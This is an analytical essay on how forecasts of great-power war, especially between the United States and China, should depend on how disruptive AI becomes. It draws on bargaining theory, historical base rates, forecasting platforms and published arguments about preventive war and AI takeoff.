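# Transformative AI and the probability of great-power war: how war forecasts should depend on how disruptive AI turns out to be

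## What is being forecast, and why AI might cause a war

A great-power war is direct, large-scale fighting between the armed forces of two or more of the world's strongest states. Most analysts today have in mind the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and lead in artificial intelligence (AI). People who forecast such wars usually start from the base rate, meaning how often great powers have fought in the past. People who forecast AI try to estimate when machines will match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, a threshold called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how much will change once they do. The combined forecast of 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 (cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Many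 observers now expect AGI within a decade.

People seldom consider whether a change in their AGI forecast should change their forecast of great-power war. More disruptive AI could make war more likely by increasing what states stand to gain from winning. But a disruption that affects both rivals at once may leave neither with anything to gain by fighting, and some government uses of AI, such as monitoring arms-control agreements, would make war less likely. Whether more disruptive AI should raise the forecast depends on which war one means, what "disruptive" means, and why states fight at all when war is so destructive.

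### Three events that forecasters confuse

The broadest event being forecast is **any great-power war**, whatever its cause. This includes a war that starts with a collision at sea during an old territorial dispute, even if AI played no part in it.

A narrower event is **a war in which AI played a part**, meaning a great-power war that would probably not have broken out when it did without AI. AI has to contribute to the outbreak. Its use in the fighting is not enough, because armed forces now use AI for so many purposes that almost any great-power war would qualify. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relays an account of how AI could contribute to an outbreak. A source told CNN that in the spring of 2026 the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified the materials on board, and that the episode "almost started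 a war". One source is weak evidence, and preparing to intercept a ship is several steps away from large-scale fighting. But if those steps had followed, AI would have helped to cause a war in which neither side was fighting about AI.

The narrowest event is **a war over AI supremacy**, in which at least one side fights mainly to gain or keep a lead in advanced AI, or to deny one to a rival. The standard example is a strike on a rival's data centres to stop it from training a new system. Such a strike counts as a great-power war only if large-scale fighting follows, and not if the rival doesn't respond or responds only with sanctions.

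A war over Taiwan would be hard to classify. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that its disputed status already raises fears of a Sino-American conflict. If China attacked the island for the reasons it has given for decades, and would have done so in the same year without AI, the war would belong only to the broadest category. If worry about chips decided the timing, AI would have played a part. It would be a war over AI supremacy only if one side fought mainly for the chips and the lead in AI that they support. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about Taiwan and still report different probabilities because they classified the same war differently.

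Among great-power wars, the three events are nested, so a narrower one can't be more probable than a broader one. But AI could still move their probabilities in different directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of any great-power war over some period is 10% if AI changes little. Very disruptive AI would create a 4% chance of a war over AI supremacy, but better monitoring and calmer crisis management would cut the chance of any other great-power war to 5%. The total would then be 9%, slightly lower than if AI changes little, and wars over AI supremacy would make up almost half of it, up from almost none. A forecaster who tracked only those wars would report that AI had made the world more dangerous, even though the overall chance of great-power war had fallen.

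### Magnitude and lead

"Disruptive" is ambiguous too. It can refer to **magnitude**, or how far AI changes economic and military power. At the extreme end, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. Sceptics expect more modest change because even brilliant ideas have to be procured, produced and integrated into practice before they have any effect. The magnitude may also differ between areas. For example, AI could transform a country's factories some years before it has much effect on its submarines. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, separates AI's effects on deterrence and the projection of force, on the resources behind national power, and on a state's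 ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings.

The other variable is **lead**, which is how far one state's AI is ahead of another's, in time or in capability. The balance of power shifts only when the technology matters and one side has more of it. If two rivals' armies both become ten times as effective in the same year, the magnitude is enormous but the lead is zero, and each side's chance of beating the other may be unchanged. A five-year lead in a technology that only makes staff paperwork a little quicker would not give a state a reason to go to war either.

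Arguments about AI and war often conflate how much AI changes warfare with how long the first state to build it stays ahead. A contribution to *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military advantages of AGI are uncertain and easy to overstate, and that the advantages of getting there first are smaller than one would expect. It reasons that war is highly competitive, so armed forces adapt, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. But someone could accept that AGI transforms warfare and still deny that the first state to build it stays ahead for long. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite hold roughly that view. They think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, since a rival could catch up by stealing an AI system, even though the system would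 be just as powerful.

The variables are distinct but not independent. If AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement (a scenario called an intelligence explosion), a state that is a few months ahead could end up very far ahead in capability. In that scenario, a higher magnitude tends to bring a larger lead.

### Why states fight when war costs both of them

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides. Whatever the outcome, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from this puzzle, and most later work on why rational states fight builds on that paper.

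Suppose two states quarrel over something worth 1 in total. Each has a 50% chance of winning it in a war, and the war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 0.4, such as a 50–50 or 55–45 split, leaves both better off than war. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred. It is not enough to say that they wanted the same thing, or that one was stronger than the other.

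Fearon finds two main mechanisms that can do it. One is **private information**. Each state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and each has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. Honest signals are therefore hard to tell from bluffs, and a state that mistakes a true warning for a bluff may demand too much. AI looks likely to make this worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes and missiles, and current methods of measuring them are imprecise and often wrong. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Cyber capabilities are also hard to reveal without losing them. A state can parade a missile and still have it afterward, but if it demonstrates a way into an enemy's networks, the enemy will close it.

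The other mechanism is a **commitment problem**, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour a bargain made today. Even if both sides have complete information and agree that a certain deal is better than war, they may fail to reach it, because no higher authority can enforce it and the stronger side will have a strong incentive to renegotiate.

Fearon also considers **indivisible stakes**, things that two parties cannot share, such as a throne or a holy site. He accepts that these could in principle cause a war but finds this explanation less persuasive, since states can usually add money or concessions on other matters until a deal works. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation. Two claimants to a throne could toss a coin for it instead of fighting, but the loser would still have an army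 and no reason to respect the result.

This matters for AI because people often describe the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a contest with one winner. First place can't be divided, but the winner could promise to share the wealth, medicine and security that might come with it. If Powell is right, the main concern is whether anyone could hold the winner to that promise.

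AI might also weaken both mechanisms. The same survey of the arguments by Rendall and colleagues notes that AGI could supply better information, reduce misperception and give states new ways to make binding commitments. The theory identifies which mechanisms AI would have to affect to change the risk of war, but not whether the risk would rise or fall.

### When a declining state should attack

The most important commitment problem for AI is the one that can lead to **preventive attack**, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

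Suppose state A is declining, state B is rising, and they are in dispute over stakes worth 1. If they fight today, A wins with probability p1. If they fight later, A wins with the lower probability p2. Losses from fighting equal a share cA of the stakes for A and a share cB for B.

War today is worth p1 − cA to A. If A waits, it has to live with whatever division B will honour once B is strong. At that point B could fight instead, win with probability 1 − p2, pay cB, and so expect 1 − p2 − cB. B will not settle for less than that. The most that A can hope to keep is the remainder, p2 + cB. A does better by attacking today if p1 − cA is greater than p2 + cB, or, after moving the terms around, if

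p1 − p2 > cA + cB.

In words, the drop in A's chance of winning has to be larger than the combined cost of the war to both sides. B's costs matter to A's decision because the more a later war would cost B, the more B would concede to avoid it.

Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will fall to 0.1, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The drop of 0.4 is larger than the combined loss of 0.2, so A attacks. War today is worth 0.4 to A, while the best later deal is worth 0.2. If A's chance will fall only to 0.4, the drop is 0.1 and the best later deal is worth 0.5, so A does not attack. A also does not attack if its chance will fall to 0.1 but each side would lose 0.5 by fighting, because war today is then worth nothing to A and the best later deal is worth 0.6.

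A side's probability of winning can't drop by more than 1, so once the two sides' combined costs equal the whole of the stakes, no shift in power is large enough to make a preventive attack worthwhile. If a nuclear war would cost that much, magnitude and lead no longer matter unless AI also reduces the costs. It might do so by giving one side a means to disarm the other. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes. AI might also reduce the costs as a share of the stakes by raising the stakes. A leader who believes that the loser of an AI race will live under permanent domination is weighing the same destruction against a much larger loss.

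The condition rests on two strong simplifications, that the two states divide the stakes only once and that B makes no concessions before the shift. In reality, B can make concessions while it is still weak. Suppose the years before the shift account for a quarter of the total value of the stakes, and B lets A have all of that quarter. (Costs in a later war are now shares of what remains.) In the first example, A would then get 0.25 before the shift and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 afterwards, for a total of 0.4, which is exactly what it would get from war. If the period before the shift were longer, B could offer A more than war would. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. B has time to compensate A if the shift takes twenty years, but hardly any if it takes six months.

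The algebra also assumes that war today settles the matter permanently. If a bombed data centre would be rebuilt elsewhere, the value of attacking today is lower than p1 − cA. And because p2 is a belief, a government that regards superintelligence as science fiction expects no drop from p1 to p2 and so has no reason to start a preventive war, whatever its rival is building.

### Six ways from AI to war

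Bargaining theory gives general mechanisms by which wars start. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* offers six hypotheses specific to AI. Zachary Burdette, Karl P. Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, wrote the article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The first column below follows RAND's summary of the hypotheses, and the other two apply the definitions of magnitude and lead given above.

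| How AI might lead to war | Does the danger grow with magnitude? | Does it need a lead? |
|---|---|---|
| A military or economic advantage convinces leaders that they can profit from aggression | Yes | Yes |
| Fear of a rival's coming advantage leads to a preventive attack | Yes, as leaders foresee it | Yes, an expected one |
| War becomes cheaper in lives and materials | In part; good autonomous weapons would do | No |
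| Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to turn anger outwards | Yes, through the economy | No |
| AI systems take military action that nobody intended | Not necessarily | No |
| AI gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Not necessarily; better AI may reduce it | No |

The hypothesis about opportunity is incomplete without Fearon's account of why states fight rather than bargain. A state that AI has made stronger can demand more, but a rival that sees the new balance equally clearly will concede without a war. Fighting becomes likely when the weaker side doubts the advantage, and an advantage in software is easy to doubt. The hypothesis about preventive war needs no such addition, because the commitment problem already explains why bargaining would fail. The objections to it are practical. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could reliably eliminate a rival's AI programme,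 and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival state might lead a government to take such a risk again. In a separate RAND paper, Burdette and Hiwot Demelash reduce the decision whether to start a preventive war to four variables.

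RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a formal model, a game in which major powers confront each other over a third country, and concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by improving the prospects of success and lowering the economic costs. Such a model can show the direction of an effect under its own assumptions, but not its size in the world. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post that also starts from bargaining theory, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI, partly because an AGI would cost nothing to copy. But free copying also makes the software worth stealing, and theft narrows the lead. Low costs also cannot cause a war alone. If both sides know the balance of power and it is not about to change, a deal is better for both than even a low-cost war. Low costs do narrow the range of acceptable deals, so a smaller misjudgement or shift in power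 is enough to cause a war. This argument does not extend to nuclear war, because robots would not make a nuclear exchange less destructive.

AI would have to be very disruptive to cause upheaval at home, but this could happen without any country having a lead, since two countries with identical AI could both face mass unemployment. Here it is uncertain even whether AI would raise or lower the risk of war, because the economic growth it brings might ease the tensions that job losses create.

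Accidents and bad advice could cause a war even if AI does not change the balance of power. The chatbot in CNN's story could do harm without being powerful, as long as it was wrong and officers acted on what it told them. As systems improve they should make fewer mistakes, but people will also rely on them more, and it is not clear which effect will be larger. The worst accident would be a nuclear launch that no human chose. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep people in control. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation might appeal most to weaker states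 that are losing ground.

Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. They cite restraints that have worked before: leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis management limit the danger further. This is a reasonable reading of the past, but the question here is how the risk changes with the magnitude of AI. The risk could be low at every magnitude and still be three times as high at the top as at the bottom. Some restraints may also hold up less well than others as magnitude rises. Leaders' caution in a crisis has no obvious connection to how good AI is. Nuclear deterrence might have one, and if AI ever undermined it, the restraint would be missing in the same world where the motive for preventive war was strongest.

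### Joining the two forecasts

A rule from elementary probability connects the two forecasts. Divide the possible futures into levels of magnitude m, say modest, large and extreme. Then

P(war) = Σ P(m) × P(war | m),

where P(m) is the chance that AI reaches level m, P(war | m) is the chance of war on the supposition that it does (a conditional forecast), and the sum runs over all the levels. Statisticians call this the rule of total probability. Forecasters of AI supply the first factor. The hypotheses about war bear on the other, which hardly anyone states.

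The rule shows how a forecast of war should change when a forecaster's view of AI changes. Suppose a forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability from "modest" to "extreme" disruption. The chance of war then changes by 0.10 times the difference between P(war | extreme) and P(war | modest). If those are, hypothetically, 15% and 5%, the chance of war rises by one percentage point. If they are equal, it stays the same, and if war is less likely under extreme disruption than under modest disruption, it falls. The same rule accounts for lead, because P(war | m) is the average chance of war across the leads that might occur at level m, weighted by how likely each lead is at that level.

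The levels of disruption must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. The conditional forecasts must all concern the same event over the same period, so it would be an error to count every great-power war at the modest level but only wars over AI supremacy at the extreme one.

War can also affect AI progress. A war in 2029 that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories could hold AI back for years. If forecasters sorted futures by how far AI had actually got by 2040, they would count that war under "modest" AI and might conclude that modest AI is dangerous, even though the war had caused the slow progress. Defining each level by how far AI would go if no great-power war interrupted it avoids this mistake.

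## How often great powers have fought, and what forecasters make of it

Over the past five centuries, great powers have fought each other about twice per century, or a 2% chance in any one year. A forecaster who leaves AI out can start from this rate. If it still holds and each year's risk is independent of the last, the chance of at least one great-power war in n years is 1 − 0.98^n. That is about 18% over ten years and about 78% over the 75 years from 2026 to 2100.

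The second figure looks high, given how long the great powers have avoided fighting each other. Stephen Clare studied the question for the charity Founders Pledge and later wrote 80,000 Hours' career-advice profile *Great power conflict*. His estimate, published in 2022, takes the decades without such a war into account.

Clare weighs two hypotheses. The first, constant risk, is that the chance is still 2% a year and the world has been lucky. The second, durable peace, is that something changed after 1945 to lower the risk, which Clare assumes fell by 80%, to 0.4% a year. Setting aside how long the peace has lasted, he gives constant risk a weight of 65% and durable peace 35%, mainly because states still compete with no world government above them.

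He then calculated the probability of 77 years without a great-power war under each hypothesis. It is 0.98^77, or 21%, if the risk is constant and 0.996^77, or 73%, if the peace is durable. Multiplying these by the starting weights gives 0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 0.14 for constant risk and 0.35 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26 for durable peace, so the updated weights are about 35% and 65%. The chance of war over the next 77 years is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace, which gives a weighted average of 45%.

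If Clare puts 80% of the starting weight on constant risk, the forecast rises to 55%, and with 40% it falls to 35%. He thinks this range is probably too narrow. Updating the same calculation to 2026, with four more years of peace, gives about 43% for the period to 2100 and about 9% for the next ten years, half of what the simple count gives.

The result depends heavily on whether the Korean War is counted. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other there from 1950 to 1953, and Clare describes this as the last war between the soldiers of competing great powers, yet his calculation includes no such war after 1945. Counting Korea makes constant risk the better-supported hypothesis and raises the 45% to about 65%. The durable peace may have begun only after Korea, when both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, but starting the count there means choosing the date after seeing when the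 last war happened.

### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known proponent of the view that war has really declined, which he set out in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. The usual explanations for a decline are nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions, but they don't all apply equally well to great powers.

Democracies almost never fight each other, but the Soviet Union was not a democracy and neither China nor Russia is one now, so this cannot explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal found that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence lowers the risk of a fatal dispute between two countries by 32%. That is far short of the 80% cut in Clare's durable-peace hypothesis, and global trade was at a record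 high just before the First World War. Nuclear deterrence is the most plausible of the four explanations. Nuclear-armed states still get into crises with each other, but these seldom grow into wars, and the 1999 war between India and Pakistan was small. If deterrence accounts for most of the decline in war, anything that weakens deterrence could reverse that decline.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* that there has been no long-run decline in war. He counted how often two states used force against each other, adjusted for how many pairs of states were in a position to fight, and looked for years in which the rate shifted by more than chance would produce. By this measure, states used force more often during the Cold War than in any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth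 century.

His data probably make the early nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. The standard dataset, Correlates of War, counts a state before 1920 only if Britain and France both had diplomatic missions there, which leaves 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European. Another dataset, with looser criteria, counts 135. Europe was unusually calm just after the Napoleonic Wars, so his data partly compare Europe then with the whole world later. A dataset that started twenty years earlier, or that covered Asia and Africa properly, might well show a decline in war.

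In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested more directly whether the peace since 1945 reflects a change in the risk of war. He used the sizes and starting dates of 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 to simulate histories in which the underlying risk never changes. Periods as peaceful as the decades since 1945 and periods as violent as the three decades before were both fairly common in these histories. Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

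This is consistent with Pinker's view, because a test can easily miss a real change when wars are so rare. It is also consistent with Clare's, since the 77 years of peace Clare cites are about 3.5 times as probable under durable peace as under constant risk. That evidence should shift a forecaster's opinion, but it is well short of proof. A forecaster can reasonably give either hypothesis a probability between one third and two thirds, which puts the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years between roughly 9% and 13%.

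### How large the war might be

Clare also puts the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10% this century, and the chance of one that kills everyone at about 1%. He bases both estimates on Braumoeller's analysis of battle deaths. Most wars are small, with a median of about 8,000 battle deaths, but a few are enormous. Braumoeller fitted the data to a power law, a curve on which very large wars are rare but their probability never becomes negligible. On this curve, any given war has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing 30 million battle deaths and at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion.

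Clare doubles the last figure to allow for civilian deaths and assumes that a war of some kind starts every two years. Under constant risk, this gives about 38 wars by 2100 and a chance of extinction just above 2%. Under durable peace, he assumes a fifth as many wars, each half as likely to escalate that far, which gives a chance of about 0.2%. The weighted average is close to 1%.

The extinction figure is the weakest of the three because it comes from extending the curve to a war more than 100 times as deadly as any in the data. Other curves fit the same wars about as well but imply that extreme wars are much rarer. Clare has since widened his estimate to between 0.025% and 1%. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety reviewed his original figures and put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of any great-power war this century at 23.5%, about half his number.

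### What the Cold War record can show

The long peace had dozens of smaller wars inside it, many with the superpowers on opposite sides. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask what it means that none of them became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They break the path from a small war to a great-power war into four factors:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that come under pressure to escalate × (1 − share that someone de-escalates)

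They write the left-hand side as the probability of great-power war given a smaller war. The product is easier to read as the expected number of escalations per year, because the rate of smaller wars is one of the factors.

If any factor is close to zero, so is the product, and we can't tell from a record of zero which factor was responsible. Kempkey and colleagues think it was the last one, and that the pressure was high but people kept managing it. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41.4% of those cases, the adversary escalated anyway.

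It matters which factor was small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two small wars start each year, 20% of them draw in rival great powers, 25% of those create pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse 90% of these dangerous cases. The risk of a superpower war is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1% a year, and the chance of getting through a 44-year Cold War without one is 64%. If leaders defused only 80% of the dangerous cases, the risk would double to 2% a year.

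The false alarms are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. Staff had to assess each one, but more than a thousand alarms without a war could also mean that the checks were very reliable and the danger was always small. The proxy wars also leave the risk uncertain. None of the 40 escalated, but that record would be unsurprising if the chance of escalation per war were anywhere from zero to about 7%.

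In this model, AI mainly affects the factors that involve escalation. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War's safety to communication channels built over decades, hours in which to make decisions, loose ties between patrons and the forces they sponsored, and a shared understanding of each side's nuclear red lines. Autonomous weapons could leave less time for decisions, and AI-generated disinformation could make crisis messages harder to trust, though AI might also improve early warning. They judge it "somewhat likely" that this pathway raises the risk of great-power war, but accept that the increase may be small.

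Their other model covers less direct effects, such as broken trust, shifting alliances and the testing of AI weapons in other people's wars. It multiplies the ordinary rate of great-power crises, and the share of crises that become wars, by an instability factor. A factor of 1 means that smaller wars have no effect on the risk of great-power war, and a higher factor means an increased risk. They argue that the factor is probably above 1 and rising, but they don't estimate its value or the probability of great-power war, so their work can't replace the 2%.

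### What forecasters currently expect

Most of the current numbers come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its three most relevant questions are *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) and one about a US-China armed conflict that kills at least 100 people by mid-century. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied nuclear war rather than great-power war itself. Its *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

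| Event | What counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| World War Three before 2050 | At least 10 million deaths, and the countries involved have over 30% of world GDP or over half of world population. A country is involved if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths | 22% (September 2026) |
| US–China war before 2035 | A war between the two countries | 15% (November 2025) |
| US–China armed conflict before 2050 | At least 100 deaths | 49% (October 2025) |
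| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | At least 10 million deaths | 5%, median expert |

None of these quite matches the event defined at the start. A great-power war that killed a million people would not count as World War Three, but a war in which several great powers fought on the same side might. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could count as a nuclear catastrophe, but a purely conventional war between the United States and China could not.

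The two US–China figures differ partly because one question runs fifteen years longer. But MetaculusOutlooks and TomL's page also shows a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2050, the same as for 2035. The two war forecasts probably match because different people answered, 575 for the earlier date and 60 for the later one, not because forecasters see no risk between 2035 and 2050. Metaculus users think a deadly clash by mid-century is about three times as likely as a war, so they expect most clashes to stop short of war.

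An older forecasting question used a definition of great-power war that turned out to differ from what people mean by the term. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020) counted a war between any two of the ten countries with the highest military spending. The question resolved on 21 April 2024, although no new war between major powers broke out that day. That month SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, released its figures on military spending in 2023. The question probably resolved because Ukraine had moved into the top ten, so its war with Russia, already two years old, now met the definition. A replacement question defines great powers by GDP, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In November 2025 its median forecast was April 2045, but only 19 people had answered it.

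Forecasts for individual pairs of countries imply a higher total risk of war than Clare's method does. In late 2025, Metaculus users on a page by Havlickova (2021) gave a 12% chance to a US–China war, 12% to a China–India war and 2% to a China–Russia war, all by 2035. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 24%, compared with about 8% from Clare's weighted rate over nine years. The difference may come from treating India as a great power, from low thresholds for what counts as a war, or from overestimating the probability of unlikely events. Forecasters may also think the present is more dangerous than the average year since 1945.

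Track records don't show which forecasts of great-power war to trust. Nobody has a track record on such wars, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Clare's 45% estimate doesn't account for AI because it is based only on past wars. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, higher than the 22% he gets from the base-rate method. He cites AI's potential to upset the balance of power as one reason for the higher number, but doesn't estimate how much it adds. The Samotsvety forecasters discussed AI as one of several possible causes of war.

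On its World War Three question, Metaculus lists "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI means artificial superintelligence) among the factors that increase the likelihood. The forecast has moved little, from 20% in March 2023 to 22% in October 2025, 25% in June 2026 and 22% again in September. Since less time remains before 2050, the annual risk it implies has risen from about 0.8% to 1.1%. Russia's war in Ukraine and higher military spending could explain that increase as easily as AI could. An unconditional forecast can't show how much of its 22% is due to AI, though Metaculus also has a question about a third world war within five years of AGI.

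### What the count leaves out

Someone who expects AI to cause modest disruption can use Clare's weighted rate more or less unchanged. The rate is harder to apply for someone who expects extreme disruption, because it is based on past wars. A contributor to Metaculus' *Forecast Factors* reviewed 60 wars between states and judged that land disputes were the main cause of 47. Most of the others involved a great power that wanted to show its strength or change another country's government. This is one person's coding, and it covers all interstate wars, but it suggests that few past wars resemble a war over AI supremacy. The historical rate could therefore reflect the danger of border disputes accurately and still not measure this new danger.

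Forecasts by people should already account for AI. A Metaculus user who answers 22% has, in principle, averaged over every way that AI might turn out, as the rule of total probability requires. Raising that 22% because AI looks likely to be disruptive would count AI twice. Adjusting Clare's base rate for AI would not count it twice, and leaving that rate unadjusted amounts to assuming that AI will make no difference to the risk.

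Waiting for data won't help much either. Suppose AI doubled the annual risk of great-power war from 2% to 4%. The chance of ten peaceful years would fall only from 82% to 66%, so a decade without war would do little to show whether the risk had doubled. After eighty years, researchers still disagree about whether nuclear weapons changed the rate of great-power war.

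## An argument that AI could move the risk tenfold in either direction

The historical record can't show whether AI will make war more or less likely, so a forecaster might begin by admitting that they don't know which. Owen Cotton-Barratt does this in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024). He defines a takeoff as a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so that technology, including weapons, advances much faster than before. Mutually assured destruction has so far made nuclear war a bad choice for everyone, and a takeoff could change that. He suggests that, without a detailed analysis, a tenfold fall in the risk may be as likely as a tenfold rise. Even these odds would be alarming, because the annual risk already seems fairly low, so a large fall would bring a modest benefit while a large rise could be catastrophic.

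He writes about nuclear war or some other all-out global conflict, which is narrower than great-power war, so a tenfold change in that risk need not mean a tenfold change in the risk of great-power war. He offers the factor of ten only as an illustration. After going through the causes of war one by one, he expects the risk to rise.

### What a takeoff could disturb

Cotton-Barratt separates two dangers. **Fundamental instability** means that there is no longer any peaceful arrangement everyone has an interest in keeping. This could happen if a state lost its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. **Failure to navigate** means that such an arrangement exists but leaders don't find it or come to trust it in time. For example, a leader who misjudges the balance of power might hold out for terms the other side will never accept.

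Cotton-Barratt argues that AI could cause instability mainly through the commitment problem. States keep many of their promises because they will have to deal with each other again and can expect sanctions or retaliation if they cheat. A state that got far enough ahead could prevent retaliation altogether, which would give a rival that was falling behind a motive for preventive attack. Cotton-Barratt adds that if new weapons favoured the attacker, the leading state might also strike a weaker rival to stop it from developing anything destructive.

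Faster progress would also give states more secrets and make those secrets more valuable. A decisive new weapon, like a cyber capability, may be hard to demonstrate without losing the advantage it gives. Another government might start a war because it wrongly believes its rival has a lead. Like Fearon, Cotton-Barratt thinks indivisible stakes rarely cause wars, but he can imagine new stakes of this kind. For example, one state might be determined to build powerful AI while another is determined that nobody should.

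The remaining causes concern the people in charge. Leaders may not understand this year's technology, let alone next year's, and stress leads to bad decisions. A dictator who expects AI to replace human supporters has less reason to avoid an unpopular war, and even elected leaders may start to believe that voters will not decide their future. National pride could grow in unsettling times and rule out deals that require giving up some sovereignty.

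Cotton-Barratt links rational causes of war to instability and irrational ones to failure to navigate. Private information fits this scheme badly because it is a rational cause, yet two fully informed states would have found a deal, so a peaceful arrangement must have existed. The distinction is still useful for a conditional forecast. Instability should depend heavily on the magnitude of AI's effects and on how far one state leads. Failure to navigate depends more on the speed of change and the quality of leaders, and it could occur even between rivals with equally good AI.

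### What readers objected to

Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is the simpler danger to reduce. He proposes doing research that explains the strategic situation to decision-makers, encouraging the public to see AI as a shared challenge, and making agreements to share the power AI brings.

One commenter, JuanGarcia, doubted that the first two would do much, because in research on pandemics, attempts to change people's minds had negligible effects compared with practical support and removing obstacles. Cotton-Barratt replied that pandemic policy has to change how a whole population behaves, whereas preventing a nuclear war means persuading a few decision-makers, who are probably more receptive to arguments. Another reader's objection weakens this reply, because in a crisis those few people will mostly listen to defence and intelligence officials, who have classified information that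 outside analysts lack. When asked why he called this danger simpler, Cotton-Barratt conceded that the word may have been wrong. He had meant that what needs to happen is fairly obvious, even if making it happen is very hard.

One reader also questioned the word "irrational", because a leader who starts a war to stay in power may be serving his own interests at his country's expense. If so, better advice won't stop him, and an AI adviser might even help him. Cotton-Barratt hopes AI will help citizens hold such leaders to account, but another reader pointed out that leaders usually have more money and better networks than the public, and could use similar tools to steer opinion.

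### Why even odds raise the expected risk

Suppose that AI will either cut the annual risk of war to a tenth or multiply it by ten, with equal odds. The expected risk is then

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05

times the old one. Almost all of this comes from the bad outcome. A fall can remove at most the whole of the original risk, while a tenfold rise adds nine times as much again.

More generally, if AI is equally likely to multiply or divide the risk by k, the average factor is (k + 1/k)/2, which is 1.25 when k is 2 and 2.6 when k is 5. If more disruptive AI widens the range of possible effects in both directions, a forecaster should assign a higher probability to war the more disruptive AI turns out to be, even with no idea whether it will raise or lower the risk.

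The effect shrinks over longer periods, because no probability can exceed 100%. The table compares a steady risk of 1% a year with an even chance that the risk is 0.1% or 10% a year throughout. (Over ten years, the steady rate comes close to the 9% that Clare's method gives for a great-power war.)

| Period | Steady 1% a year | Even chance of 0.1% or 10% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 5.05% | 5.05 |
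| 10 years | 10% | 33% | 3.5 |
| 25 years | 22% | 48% | 2.1 |
| 50 years | 40% | 52% | 1.3 |
| 100 years | 63% | 55% | 0.9 |

At 10% a year, the chance of war within a decade is 65%, and at 0.1% a year it is 1%, which gives an average of 33%. Over a century, war is almost certain at the high rate, but the low rate leaves a good chance of peace, so a world where the risk is uncertain is slightly safer than one where it is steady.

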